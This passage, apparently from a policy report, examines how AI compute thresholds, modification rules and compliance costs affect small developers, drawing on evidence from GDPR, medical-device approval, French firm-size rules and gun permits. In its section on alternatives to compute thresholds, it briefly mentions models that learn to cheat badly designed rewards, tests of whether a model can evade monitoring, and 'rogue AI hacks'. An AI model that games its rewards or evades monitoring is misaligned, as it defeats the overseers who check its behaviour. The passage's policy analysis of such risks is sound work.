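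Both forecasts count models rather than developers, but Kumar and Manning's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many of the models come from smaller developers. They expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, or about 60 from 2025 to 2028. Assuming that another 25 passed 10^25 FLOP before 2025, that leaves about 80 of the 165 trained with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest model of their time. Most smaller developers' models would be in that group, but so would some of the cheaper models that leading companies release alongside their best ones. Smaller developers' share of the 165 is therefore probably well under half.

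### When a budget reaches the threshold

Suppose computing gets 30% cheaper each year. A training run that costs C dollars today will then cost this much after t years:

C × 0.7^t

At $2 an hour, renting the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs $14 million, which a developer with $10 million can't pay today. Next year the same run costs $9.8 million and the developer can cross the threshold, although neither its budget nor the law has changed. If the run instead starts at $19 million, the rent at the October 2026 transaction price, the developer has to wait a little under two years.

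| Money for chip rent | Years until it buys 10^25 FLOP | Years until it buys 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $190,000 | 13 | 19 |
| $10 million | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| $100 million | 0 | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, a startup with $10 million to spend on renting compute could reach the European threshold for systemic risk in 2028, so the critics are right about that threshold. They are mostly wrong about the American one, which the same startup could not reach until about 2035. A university group that can afford 10^23 FLOP today has little reason to worry about either threshold.

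The table covers only the cost of one training run. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of a model comes before the final run, in data, experiments and failed attempts. If so, the startup in the $10 million row has a total budget nearer $100 million. They use the figure to argue that companies trying to catch up have to spend large sums and shouldn't count as big just because they do. The estimate also means that a company above the threshold is richer than one would guess from its chip bill.

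Computing prices don't always fall. Rents for H100s rose during 2026, and a developer with $14 million could have rented enough of them for 10^25 FLOP in December 2025 but not in October 2026. Newer chips will probably make computing cheaper in the long run. In the analysis behind Kumar and Manning's slower growth rate, chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, which would cut the cost of an operation by almost 40% if chip prices and rents stayed the same. But a shortage can cancel that saving for a year or more, so forecasts of when startups will cross a threshold depend partly on rental prices.

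### Strong models below the threshold

A startup that can afford to train a model above a threshold may not need to, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, compute that would cost about $5 million to rent at the October price. Even at the threefold rate that the draft treaty's sponsors use, the requirement would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

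Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. In a later essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, although o1 also took longer to answer each question. Epoch AI thinks the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pre-training. A legal compute total that counts all operations equally would have risen by less than 10%.

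Distillation makes the compute count even less informative. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with about 3% as much training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the smaller model, although much of what it learned depended on the larger model's training. Tools such as web search and code editors can also make a finished model far more useful without adding any training compute.

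These gains help explain Kaplan's December disclosure that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. His remarks appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. This account flatters Anthropic, but publishing the compute figure also gives competitors useful information.

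The disclosure is a reason to lower the forecasts for 10^26. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If those estimates were also too high for other companies' models, fewer models are above the threshold than the databases show. The forecasts also assume that leading companies will keep greatly increasing the compute they use to train individual models. Anthropic has bought much more compute, but evidently not all of it went into larger training runs.

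How far this will go is uncertain. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 need about a third as much compute for the same result, so that a model like Fable 5.0, which he thinks may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would now take 10^26. On that guess, the strongest models remain above the American threshold for now. backslashN worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor will soon be enough to train dangerous models. If that happened, governments would have a reason to extend the rules to much smaller developers, largely regardless of chip prices.

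Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called the narrower coverage a mistake. McCandlish says an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

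A fixed threshold can therefore cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Suppose a heavily funded startup uses an unremarkable method and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model. It has to publish a report in California. A leading company with better methods uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a much stronger model and doesn't have to publish a report for that model. The startup's duties are light, but the rule gives the state information about the less dangerous of the two models.

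Anthropic recommends a lower threshold, but only for large developers. According to McCandlish, the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes its training is more efficient than its rivals'. The lower threshold would not affect startups if the final bill still applied only to large developers. If a legislature removed that limit but kept the lower threshold, every startup in the $100 million row of the table would immediately be covered.

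### Who is charged with the original training

Most small developers start from someone else's model, so whether a threshold covers them depends on whose compute is counted. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes the legal provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Below that, the developer has none of a provider's duties.

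The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked case took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that, the limit for modifying the model without becoming a provider, is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $4 million in rent. The person who fine-tunes it for $800 uses one five-thousandth of that limit. Even a substantial effort can stay below it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training, according to Epoch AI. A startup that had done the same work on DeepSeek's open weights would not have become a provider.

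A modifier that crosses the one-third mark has to document only its own changes if the new model is an ordinary general-purpose one. Compliance costs more if the modification also takes the total past 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a startup begins with an open model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which costs $5.7 million. It has passed the one-third mark, and because the Act counts cumulative compute, its model stands at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would presumably fall under the systemic-risk duties. If those duties cost $7 million a year, as assumed earlier, a year of compliance would cost more than the training.

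Because the limit is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it is strictest for people who work with small models. Someone who modifies a 10^23 FLOP model reaches it after spending about $63,000 on rented compute. A company that spends nearly $29 million to add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 5 × 10^25 stays under it. The Commission calls the fraction indicative, so it could decide otherwise in a case like the company's.

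Secrecy about the original model can also hurt the modifier. If the modifier doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would lower the limit from $4 million of rented compute to $63,000. Most developers of open models publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate compute with the rule of thumb, but a startup should check that these figures are available before it begins. More modifiers will also reach the limit if they keep increasing their use of reinforcement learning.

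The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "substantial modification" where the EU uses a fraction. Officials can therefore consider what changed in a model as well as how much computing the change took, which is sensible when a small amount of training can add a dangerous ability. But a startup planning three weeks of reinforcement learning would find it harder to tell in advance whether officials will call the result substantial. The bill's definition of a developer adds to the doubt because it may or may not count the original training. If only the modifier's own computing counts, almost no startup has to worry about the phrase. If the original training also counts, the phrase could determine whether a company with a $1 million training budget has to report to the Department of Commerce.

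Appenzeller and Perault think no such rule can work for long, because developers increasingly build their models from other developers' models. They ask what a model cost if one company spent $40 million on pre-training and a second spent $10 million refining the result. Their best example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its V3 model, collected examples of the resulting model's reasoning, and used them to fine-tune a model from Meta's Llama family. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the fine-tuning cost under $1,000 and that all of DeepSeek's and Meta's related research cost nearly $1 billion.

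The same trouble arises with FLOP. The Llama model had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the distilled model's total depends on what the regulator includes:

| Training that counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The final fine-tuning only, at 1,000 tokens per example | 4 × 10^20 FLOP |
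| Also Llama's training | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also V3's pre-training | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the reinforcement learning that produced R1 | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model is a hobby project on the first line and passes the European threshold for systemic risk on the last. Merging leads to an even odder result. A program can combine the weights of two existing models with almost no training, so if regulators added up the compute used for the originals, someone could produce a model counted as above 10^25 FLOP in an afternoon on a single rented server.

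This is a good objection to rules that add everything together, but a much weaker one to a rule that counts only what the developer itself used, since any company can work that out from its own chip rental bills. Such a rule, however, leaves out the cheap distilled models that make people worry about thresholds. Erben and colleagues want regulators to count all the computing that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They admit that any definition encourages developers to design training methods that get around it.

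Another study in the same series for the Commission proposes judging a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed. That would be fairer to someone whose expensive training changed the behaviour little. But the modifier would have to test both versions, which could easily cost more than an $800 fine-tuning run.

### Ways of changing the threshold

Regulators can review a threshold periodically, tie it to an index or set it relative to the largest model. The EU's Act provides for the Commission to update its threshold as technology changes. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, who were outside experts, suggested reviewing it twice a year. They recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In 2026 Anthropic recommended that the United States adopt the EU's threshold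 of 10^25.

Erben and colleagues want a list short enough for officials to examine properly, which requires a higher threshold as developers train more large models. They also point out that society may learn to cope with an ability that was dangerous when it first appeared. Anthropic, however, wants the rules to keep covering strong models as training gets more efficient, which requires a lower threshold. Kaplan's disclosure makes the European increase look less attractive, since most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below the new threshold, although the Commission could still have designated them individually.

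A review lets officials weigh all this, but it depends on them acting quickly, and Appenzeller and Perault doubt that they can. They give the example of Pause AI, a campaign group that proposed in 2023 that any model with more than a billion parameters should require government approval. Two years later, people were using open models with up to 670 billion parameters, and the proposed limit would have covered nearly everyone with a competitive product.

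An index avoids the wait, but someone has to choose what it follows. In the next table, the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP. Each year, computing is assumed to get 30% cheaper, training methods to become six times as efficient, and the largest run, now 10^26 FLOP, to grow 4.5-fold, which is about the historical rate. The last column gives the compute needed today to train a model of the same ability.

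| Method | Threshold after two years | Rent to reach it | Same ability today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it fixed | 10^25 FLOP | $9 million | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Raise it as computing gets cheaper | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Lower it as training gets more efficient | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $260,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Keep it at a tenth of the largest run | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

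If the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper, a startup with $10 million stays exempt indefinitely, but increasingly capable models become exempt too. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient keeps the same abilities covered, but also brings in university groups within two years. No single number of operations can both exempt small developers and cover the same abilities for long, so if the compute threshold is to follow ability, an exemption for small developers needs some other test.

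The relative method keeps regulators' workload steadiest. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. Erben and colleagues suggest the same fraction as one option. This method suits regulators who want to learn about new abilities when they first appear, and it leaves small developers alone as long as the leading developers' training runs keep growing. But it does not cover small models with an ability that was alarming in the leading models two years ago and is now cheap to develop.

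A threshold tied to the largest training run also makes every developer's duties depend on one company. If a well-funded company with a poor method trained a model at 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it. If the leaders stopped making larger training runs, the threshold would stop rising, and cheaper computing would bring startups up to it, just as under a fixed threshold. Officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually hide. A startup raising money for a run next year couldn't tell its investors whether the law would cover it. Erben and colleagues would reduce the dependence on one company by following the general trend in large models instead of the single largest one.

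OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies base shared limits partly on pre-training loss. Both better methods and more computing can lower loss, so a limit on loss would catch an efficient developer that a compute threshold misses. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that companies break up text in different ways, which makes their loss figures hard to compare. Pre-training loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training.

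According to IT之家, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have applied to GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

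He would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, checks on whether it can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company. In California's November recommendations, the Governor also looks beyond the size of a training run, proposing a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successor. These measures would catch a strong model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But they take staff and money, and a startup can't predict the results before training, as it can predict its compute use.

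## What compliance costs have done to small firms in other industries

The claim that compliance is regressive has so far rested on hypothetical budgets, because AI laws are too new to have produced real figures. But economists have measured what older laws cost firms of different sizes. They have most closely studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

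The GDPR applies to a two-person app studio as well as to Google, with only minor relief for small firms, so it is a good case for studying whether compliance costs burden small firms disproportionately. But its effects are hard to measure because it also applies to companies outside Europe that serve people there, which leaves researchers few firms it doesn't cover to use as a comparison.

### Apps that disappeared

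*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter. Around 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when GDPR enforcement began, and by the end of that year the number available had fallen by about a third. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%.

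The apps that left had few users, with a combined market share averaging 3.3%, so the public lost little. The loss of new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues infer that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of new apps also deters nearly half of those that would have succeeded. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

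In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then cleaned up its store for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

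Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought the dates didn't fit. They also found that 30% of apps asking for sensitive data left within a quarter, against 16% of those that didn't ask. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the law or Google's removals could explain the difference. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left, while the rates for six distant countries ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, but one would expect much the same numbers if Google had caused the exits.

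The number of new apps arriving in Apple's store also roughly halved by late 2018, so a clear-out of Google's store cannot explain both falls, though some other worldwide change might.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. This is more direct evidence that the law led some developers to give up products, and the survey left out anyone who had quit the business. It still doesn't show that small developers suffered more than large ones, since a large company may also drop an app that hardly anyone uses.

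### Websites that kept Google

A law can favour large companies by changing which companies customers choose. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos, and under the GDPR a careless vendor could expose the website to penalties. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, checked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France.

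A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. The market had also become 17% more concentrated on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

The index for the whole market was back at its old level by the end of 2018, but advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6% more concentrated. Weak enforcement may partly explain the recovery, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the law, so Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the results from the first week than on those from later months.

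Fixed compliance costs don't explain this pattern very well. If they had caused it, medium-sized vendors should have gained on tiny ones. But when Johnson and colleagues left out Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6%. Websites seem to have preferred the two companies they knew best or valued most, which didn't help medium-sized vendors. Customers could also pass over an exempt AI startup, as in the earlier example of hospitals that insist on audits.

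### Investment in new companies

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in Europe, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 18%. The drop was larger for companies selling to consumers (23%) than for those selling to businesses (12%).

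Foreign investors withdrew most. The number of their EU deals fell by 22% and the average size by 42%, again relative to the United States, while deals by investors from the company's own country fell by 12% and 28%. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors had a better idea of how strictly regulators would enforce the law. If so, part of the damage came from uncertainty rather than compliance, and clearer rules might have prevented that part. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same years, found that American investors partly made up for their withdrawal by joining deals led by Europeans.

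These figures probably overstate how much investment the law destroyed, because some of the money may have moved to the United States. Suppose each side has 100 deals a month and ten move from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 and America 110, so Europe has fallen 18% relative to America, although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. Jia and colleagues found a similar fall when they compared Europe with countries other than the United States, but investors could have moved money to those countries too. Where the money went makes little difference to a European founder looking for a first investor.

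The timing of the GDPR's effects is relevant to the earlier argument that a licence can reduce a startup's value years before the startup needs one. Investors knew from April 2016 that the GDPR was coming, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found considerably smaller effects between adoption and enforcement than afterwards. Investors may have paid little attention until the law was about to apply. The comparison with licensing is imperfect because the GDPR did not let officials refuse a company permission to exist, and a risk of refusal might worry investors sooner.

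### Costs and profits

Two studies examine how the GDPR affected companies that stayed in business. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used the records of a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones, in a sample of about 37,000 firms. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data than the American ones and had cut their computing by 15%.

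Demirer and colleagues estimated from these changes that data became 22% more expensive for firms on average, with smaller increases for larger firms. That supports the claim that compliance is regressive. But data makes up a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers.

Those percentages leave out much of what critics of AI licensing worry about. Demirer and colleagues estimated only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data, and excluded largely fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary. They also limited the sample to firms that had used the provider steadily since well before enforcement, so it contains no companies that the law prevented from starting. The fixed costs could be much larger, but the surveys they cite are little help in measuring them because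 their estimates range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest.

Actual fines were often far below the legal maximum. A quarter of the 1,730 fines that Demirer and colleagues found in public records were under €2,000, and restaurants were among those fined. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million. A startup might reasonably expect regulators to fine a small offender less than that, but it can't count on it.

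*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) used the accounts of 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries to test whether those selling more to European consumers did worse after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales didn't change, which suggests that the law hurt them by raising costs. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect faded after about a year, which would fit with firms mainly paying once for new systems.

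An average fall in profits of 2.1% is modest, and there are reasons to treat the estimate cautiously. Frey and Presidente excluded EU companies because they couldn't separate the law's effects there from other changes in the European economy. Their data also contain too few small and unproductive firms, and they don't insist that the GDPR caused the fall. Much larger figures from an earlier version of the study still circulate. Tech Monitor reported that profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones.

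### Approval before sale

Makers of high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell them in the United States, whereas the GDPR never required companies to get permission to sell. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval times for the first device of a new type with those for later devices of the same type.

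The first device of its type took 34% longer to approve than later ones, a difference of about 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. She found little connection between the delay and how new the technology was. Approval became much faster once the regulator had published clear guidelines for a type of device, so the first applicant seems to have waited longer because officials needed time to decide what to ask for.

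Small firms were less often first. This fits the idea that they can't afford the longer wait, although they may also lack the money for clinical trials or the staff to run several projects at once. For the startup described earlier, which spends $1 million a month and has raised $15 million, an extra 7.2 months would use almost half of what it raised.

If governments licensed AI models, the largest companies would usually be the first to apply for a license for a model with a new level of ability. A startup applying two years later might benefit from the guidelines officials had written by then. It would lose that advantage if it used an unusual method, such as a new kind of network that the standard tests didn't suit, because it would be the first applicant of its type. The American AI Security Act has a 60-day deadline for reviews, which would prevent delays as long as those for medical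 devices.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Many governments protect small firms by exempting them from some rules. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must comply with additional labour laws, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this threshold costs.

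Far more firms have 49 employees than 50. Some of them would have grown if doing so had brought no extra legal costs. Garicano and colleagues calculate that the additional duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees and a wage bill of €2 million, that would be €46,000 a year. The whole economy loses between 0.9% and 3.4% of national income, depending on how easily wages can fall. In their model, the exempt firms gain because larger firms hire fewer people, which lowers wages.

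The more a company's costs jump when it crosses an AI threshold, the more the threshold would discourage growth. Under the earlier assumptions, full duties cost $7 million a year and lighter ones $1 million, so a company crossing California's $500 million revenue threshold would pay $6 million more a year. If each extra dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit, another $12 million of sales would cover the difference. Only a company that expected to end up between $500 million and $512 million would have a reason to hold back, and few companies can control their sales that precisely.

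The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives developers a much stronger reason to stay below it. A startup that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10^24 and end up with an only slightly worse model. It would save about $1 million in chip rent and, on the same assumptions, $7 million a year in compliance costs. Developers also choose their compute in advance, so they can stop just short of the threshold much more easily than a firm can control its sales.

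### Where compliance takes the largest share

Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic (2022) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the smallest firms do not always spend the largest share of their money on compliance, which they would if only fixed costs mattered. They estimated how much of the wage bill pays for complying with government rules, using records of the jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each job.

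The average share was 1.34%. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees, and then fell. A likely reason for the rise is that many American laws exempt employers below a certain size. Larger employers have to obey most of the rules, and their share seems to fall with size because they can spread fixed costs over more employees.

The method probably understates the burden on the smallest firms. It counts only the wages of a firm's own employees, but a shop with six staff may pay an outside accountant or lawyer, or leave the paperwork to an owner who takes no wage. Trebbi and colleagues also can't observe businesses that never opened. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that regulation in general burdens the smallest firms most, especially where a law exempts them.

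AI rules with thresholds should produce a more extreme version of the same pattern. Under the assumed costs, a company just below $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on California's lighter duties, while one just above would spend 1.4% on the full duties. A company with $15 billion in revenue would spend under 0.5% even if full compliance cost it ten times as much. Companies that have recently outgrown an exemption are therefore most at risk.

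### Where the 17% figure comes from

Commentators often say that the EU's AI Act will add 17% to the price of AI. The figure comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, prepared for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published the study on 21 April 2021, and DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* presented the figure as a share of total AI investment costs.

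As Moritz Laurer and two colleagues explained in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the study's 17% figure applies only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as assessing students. The figure also assumes that the developer doesn't already do anything the Act requires, not even checking that its system is accurate. The study estimated that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, so even on that assumption the average across all AI spending would be 1.7%.

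Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, left out both conditions in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which also predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20%. According to CEPS, he probably got the €31 billion by taking 17% of all the money that Europeans might invest in AI between 2021 and 2025. Taking 17% of a tenth of that money gives about €3 billion, before subtracting anything for work that companies already do.

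Mueller's other well-known figure is a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check and document its work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller presumably added one year's maintenance to the upper setup figure, which gives €401,400.

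He defended the sum in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had a quality management system, so counting its cost would be misleading. Their argument is fair for a manufacturer of medical scanners but weaker for a startup, which is least likely to have such a system. So €400,000 is a plausible upper estimate for a new company's first year with a high-risk product. A second product would add less than that, because the company could use the same system.

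People have repeated both figures without their conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites CEPS for the claim that compliance could take up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, without limiting it to high-risk systems. The €31 billion is still in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That article also gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 people, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, but it makes clear that these apply only if the company's product is high-risk.

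None of these figures covers the duties on large general-purpose models. Legislators added separate rules for those models after the 2021 proposal. The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, so they can apply to a startup that sells hiring software and has never trained a large model. The systemic-risk duties depend mainly on training compute and require different work, such as testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

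The amounts of money are also too different for a percentage to carry over. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000, and 17% of that is €29,000. Seventeen percent of the chip rent would be $32 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and $3.2 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. There is no reason testing the first model should cost ten times as much as testing the second.

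The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined the more relevant question of how large compliance costs would be relative to the total investment in a general-purpose model, but it analysed a draft article that legislators later rewrote.

Measured costs are still scarce in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies can't yet say what full compliance costs. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, estimates that following the AI Act's technical standards will cost small and medium-sized companies from about €200,000 a year. It projects about 35 standards and estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one. These figures are forecasts for high-risk systems. For the largest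 models, the closest thing to an observed cost is still the size of Anthropic's compliance and safety teams.

### Laws for every firm and laws above a threshold

The findings on the GDPR apply most directly to AI rules that apply regardless of a firm's size, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP and for high-risk systems. A university spin-off with only a few employees could face either set of duties. The German app survey gives reason to expect that some developers this small will withdraw a product or never release it, even if the average firm's costs rise by less than 1%.

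The California, New York and Illinois laws cover a few very rich companies, and startups below their compute threshold have no compliance costs to drive them out of business. The fall in new apps and in venture deals followed a rule that covered nearly everyone, so critics are mistaken to cite it as a forecast for these laws.

Regulation can still cost exempt developers money indirectly. Frey and Presidente found that companies buying services from European digital firms also lost profits after 2018, partly because they spent more on research to develop technology that complied with the GDPR. Similarly, an AI startup that builds its product on a large company's model would have to rebuild the product if that company had to change or withdraw the model.

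## What permits and fees have done to individual buyers and scientists

A firm can often pass the cost of a permit on to its customers, but someone who buys a gun or studies a dangerous virus on a three-year grant usually can't. American governments have restricted both activities for decades, so there are good figures on how many people applied for permission and how many got it. Much less is known about who the applicants were, because permit offices seldom publish their incomes, and the offices have no record of people who decided not to apply.

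### Fees and training for gun carriers

Many American states require a permit to carry a concealed handgun. In 2022 the fee ranged from $5 in South Carolina to $200 in New Jersey, and New York, Maryland and Illinois each required 16 hours of training, according to *Beyond Bruen* (Donohue, Benavides and colleagues, 2024). Those 16 hours are worth $240 to a worker who earns $15 an hour, on top of the fee and whatever the instructor charges.

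The economist John Lott, who favours letting more people carry guns, argues that these costs keep poor people from getting permits. The Washington Times (2023) reports his finding that under 5% of adults had a permit in Illinois, where fees and training cost more than $400, compared with 23% in neighbouring Indiana, where a permit was free. Lott also told Fox News that many more people in poor, heavily minority zip codes get permits when costs are lower.

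The comparison of Illinois with Indiana is weak evidence. Illinois banned concealed carrying until 2013, so its residents had much less time to get permits. Indiana abolished its fee only in 2021, so it probably issued many of those permits while it still charged for them.

Lott also found that when states stopped requiring a permit but still offered one, the share of permits going to women and to Black people fell noticeably. NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites this finding with approval. Lott takes it as a sign that both groups are sensitive to the price. He could be right, since they seem to have been quickest to skip the paperwork once it was optional. But people in those states could carry a gun without a permit, so we can't tell from the permit figures whether more women or Black people ended up carrying.

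Donohue and colleagues used a better design. They collected permit numbers from 30 states for 2000 to 2022 and looked at what happened when a state changed its requirements. States with stricter training requirements issued fewer permits, but the number of permits did not change significantly when a state changed its fee or training hours. This suggests that the gap between strict and lenient states has other causes.

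This doesn't settle the matter, because there were few changes to study. States changed their training hours only four times, always reducing them, and their fees seven times. Most of the fee changes were small, such as from under $50 to between $50 and $100. The data also include the number of permits but not applicants' incomes. In a state that issues tens of thousands of permits, a $100 fee might deter a few hundred poor applicants while barely changing the total.

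Donohue and colleagues also looked at whether the training improved safety, as intended. Changes in the requirements had no clear effect on violent crime, accidental injuries or children's access to guns. They note that many of the shooting tests are so easy that they don't separate good shooters from bad ones. If so, applicants have been spending money and time for very little benefit.

### Eligibility and official discretion

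Eligibility rules can matter much more than fees, as New Jersey's gun carry permits show. Until June 2022, the state gave these permits only to people who could show a particular need for one. The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Bruen* that states can't require this. WRNJ Radio reports about 35,000 applications between December 2019 and February 2024, of which only about 1,600 came before the change. Police received almost 77,000 applications between the ruling and the end of May 2025, according to *New Jersey gun-rights advocates target racial disparities in carry permit denials* (DiFilippo, 2025).

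Applications rose from about 50 a month to about 2,200, even though New Jersey raised its fees in December 2022. Most of the new applicants had presumably wanted a permit before, or at least been open to getting one, but had not applied because they expected a refusal.

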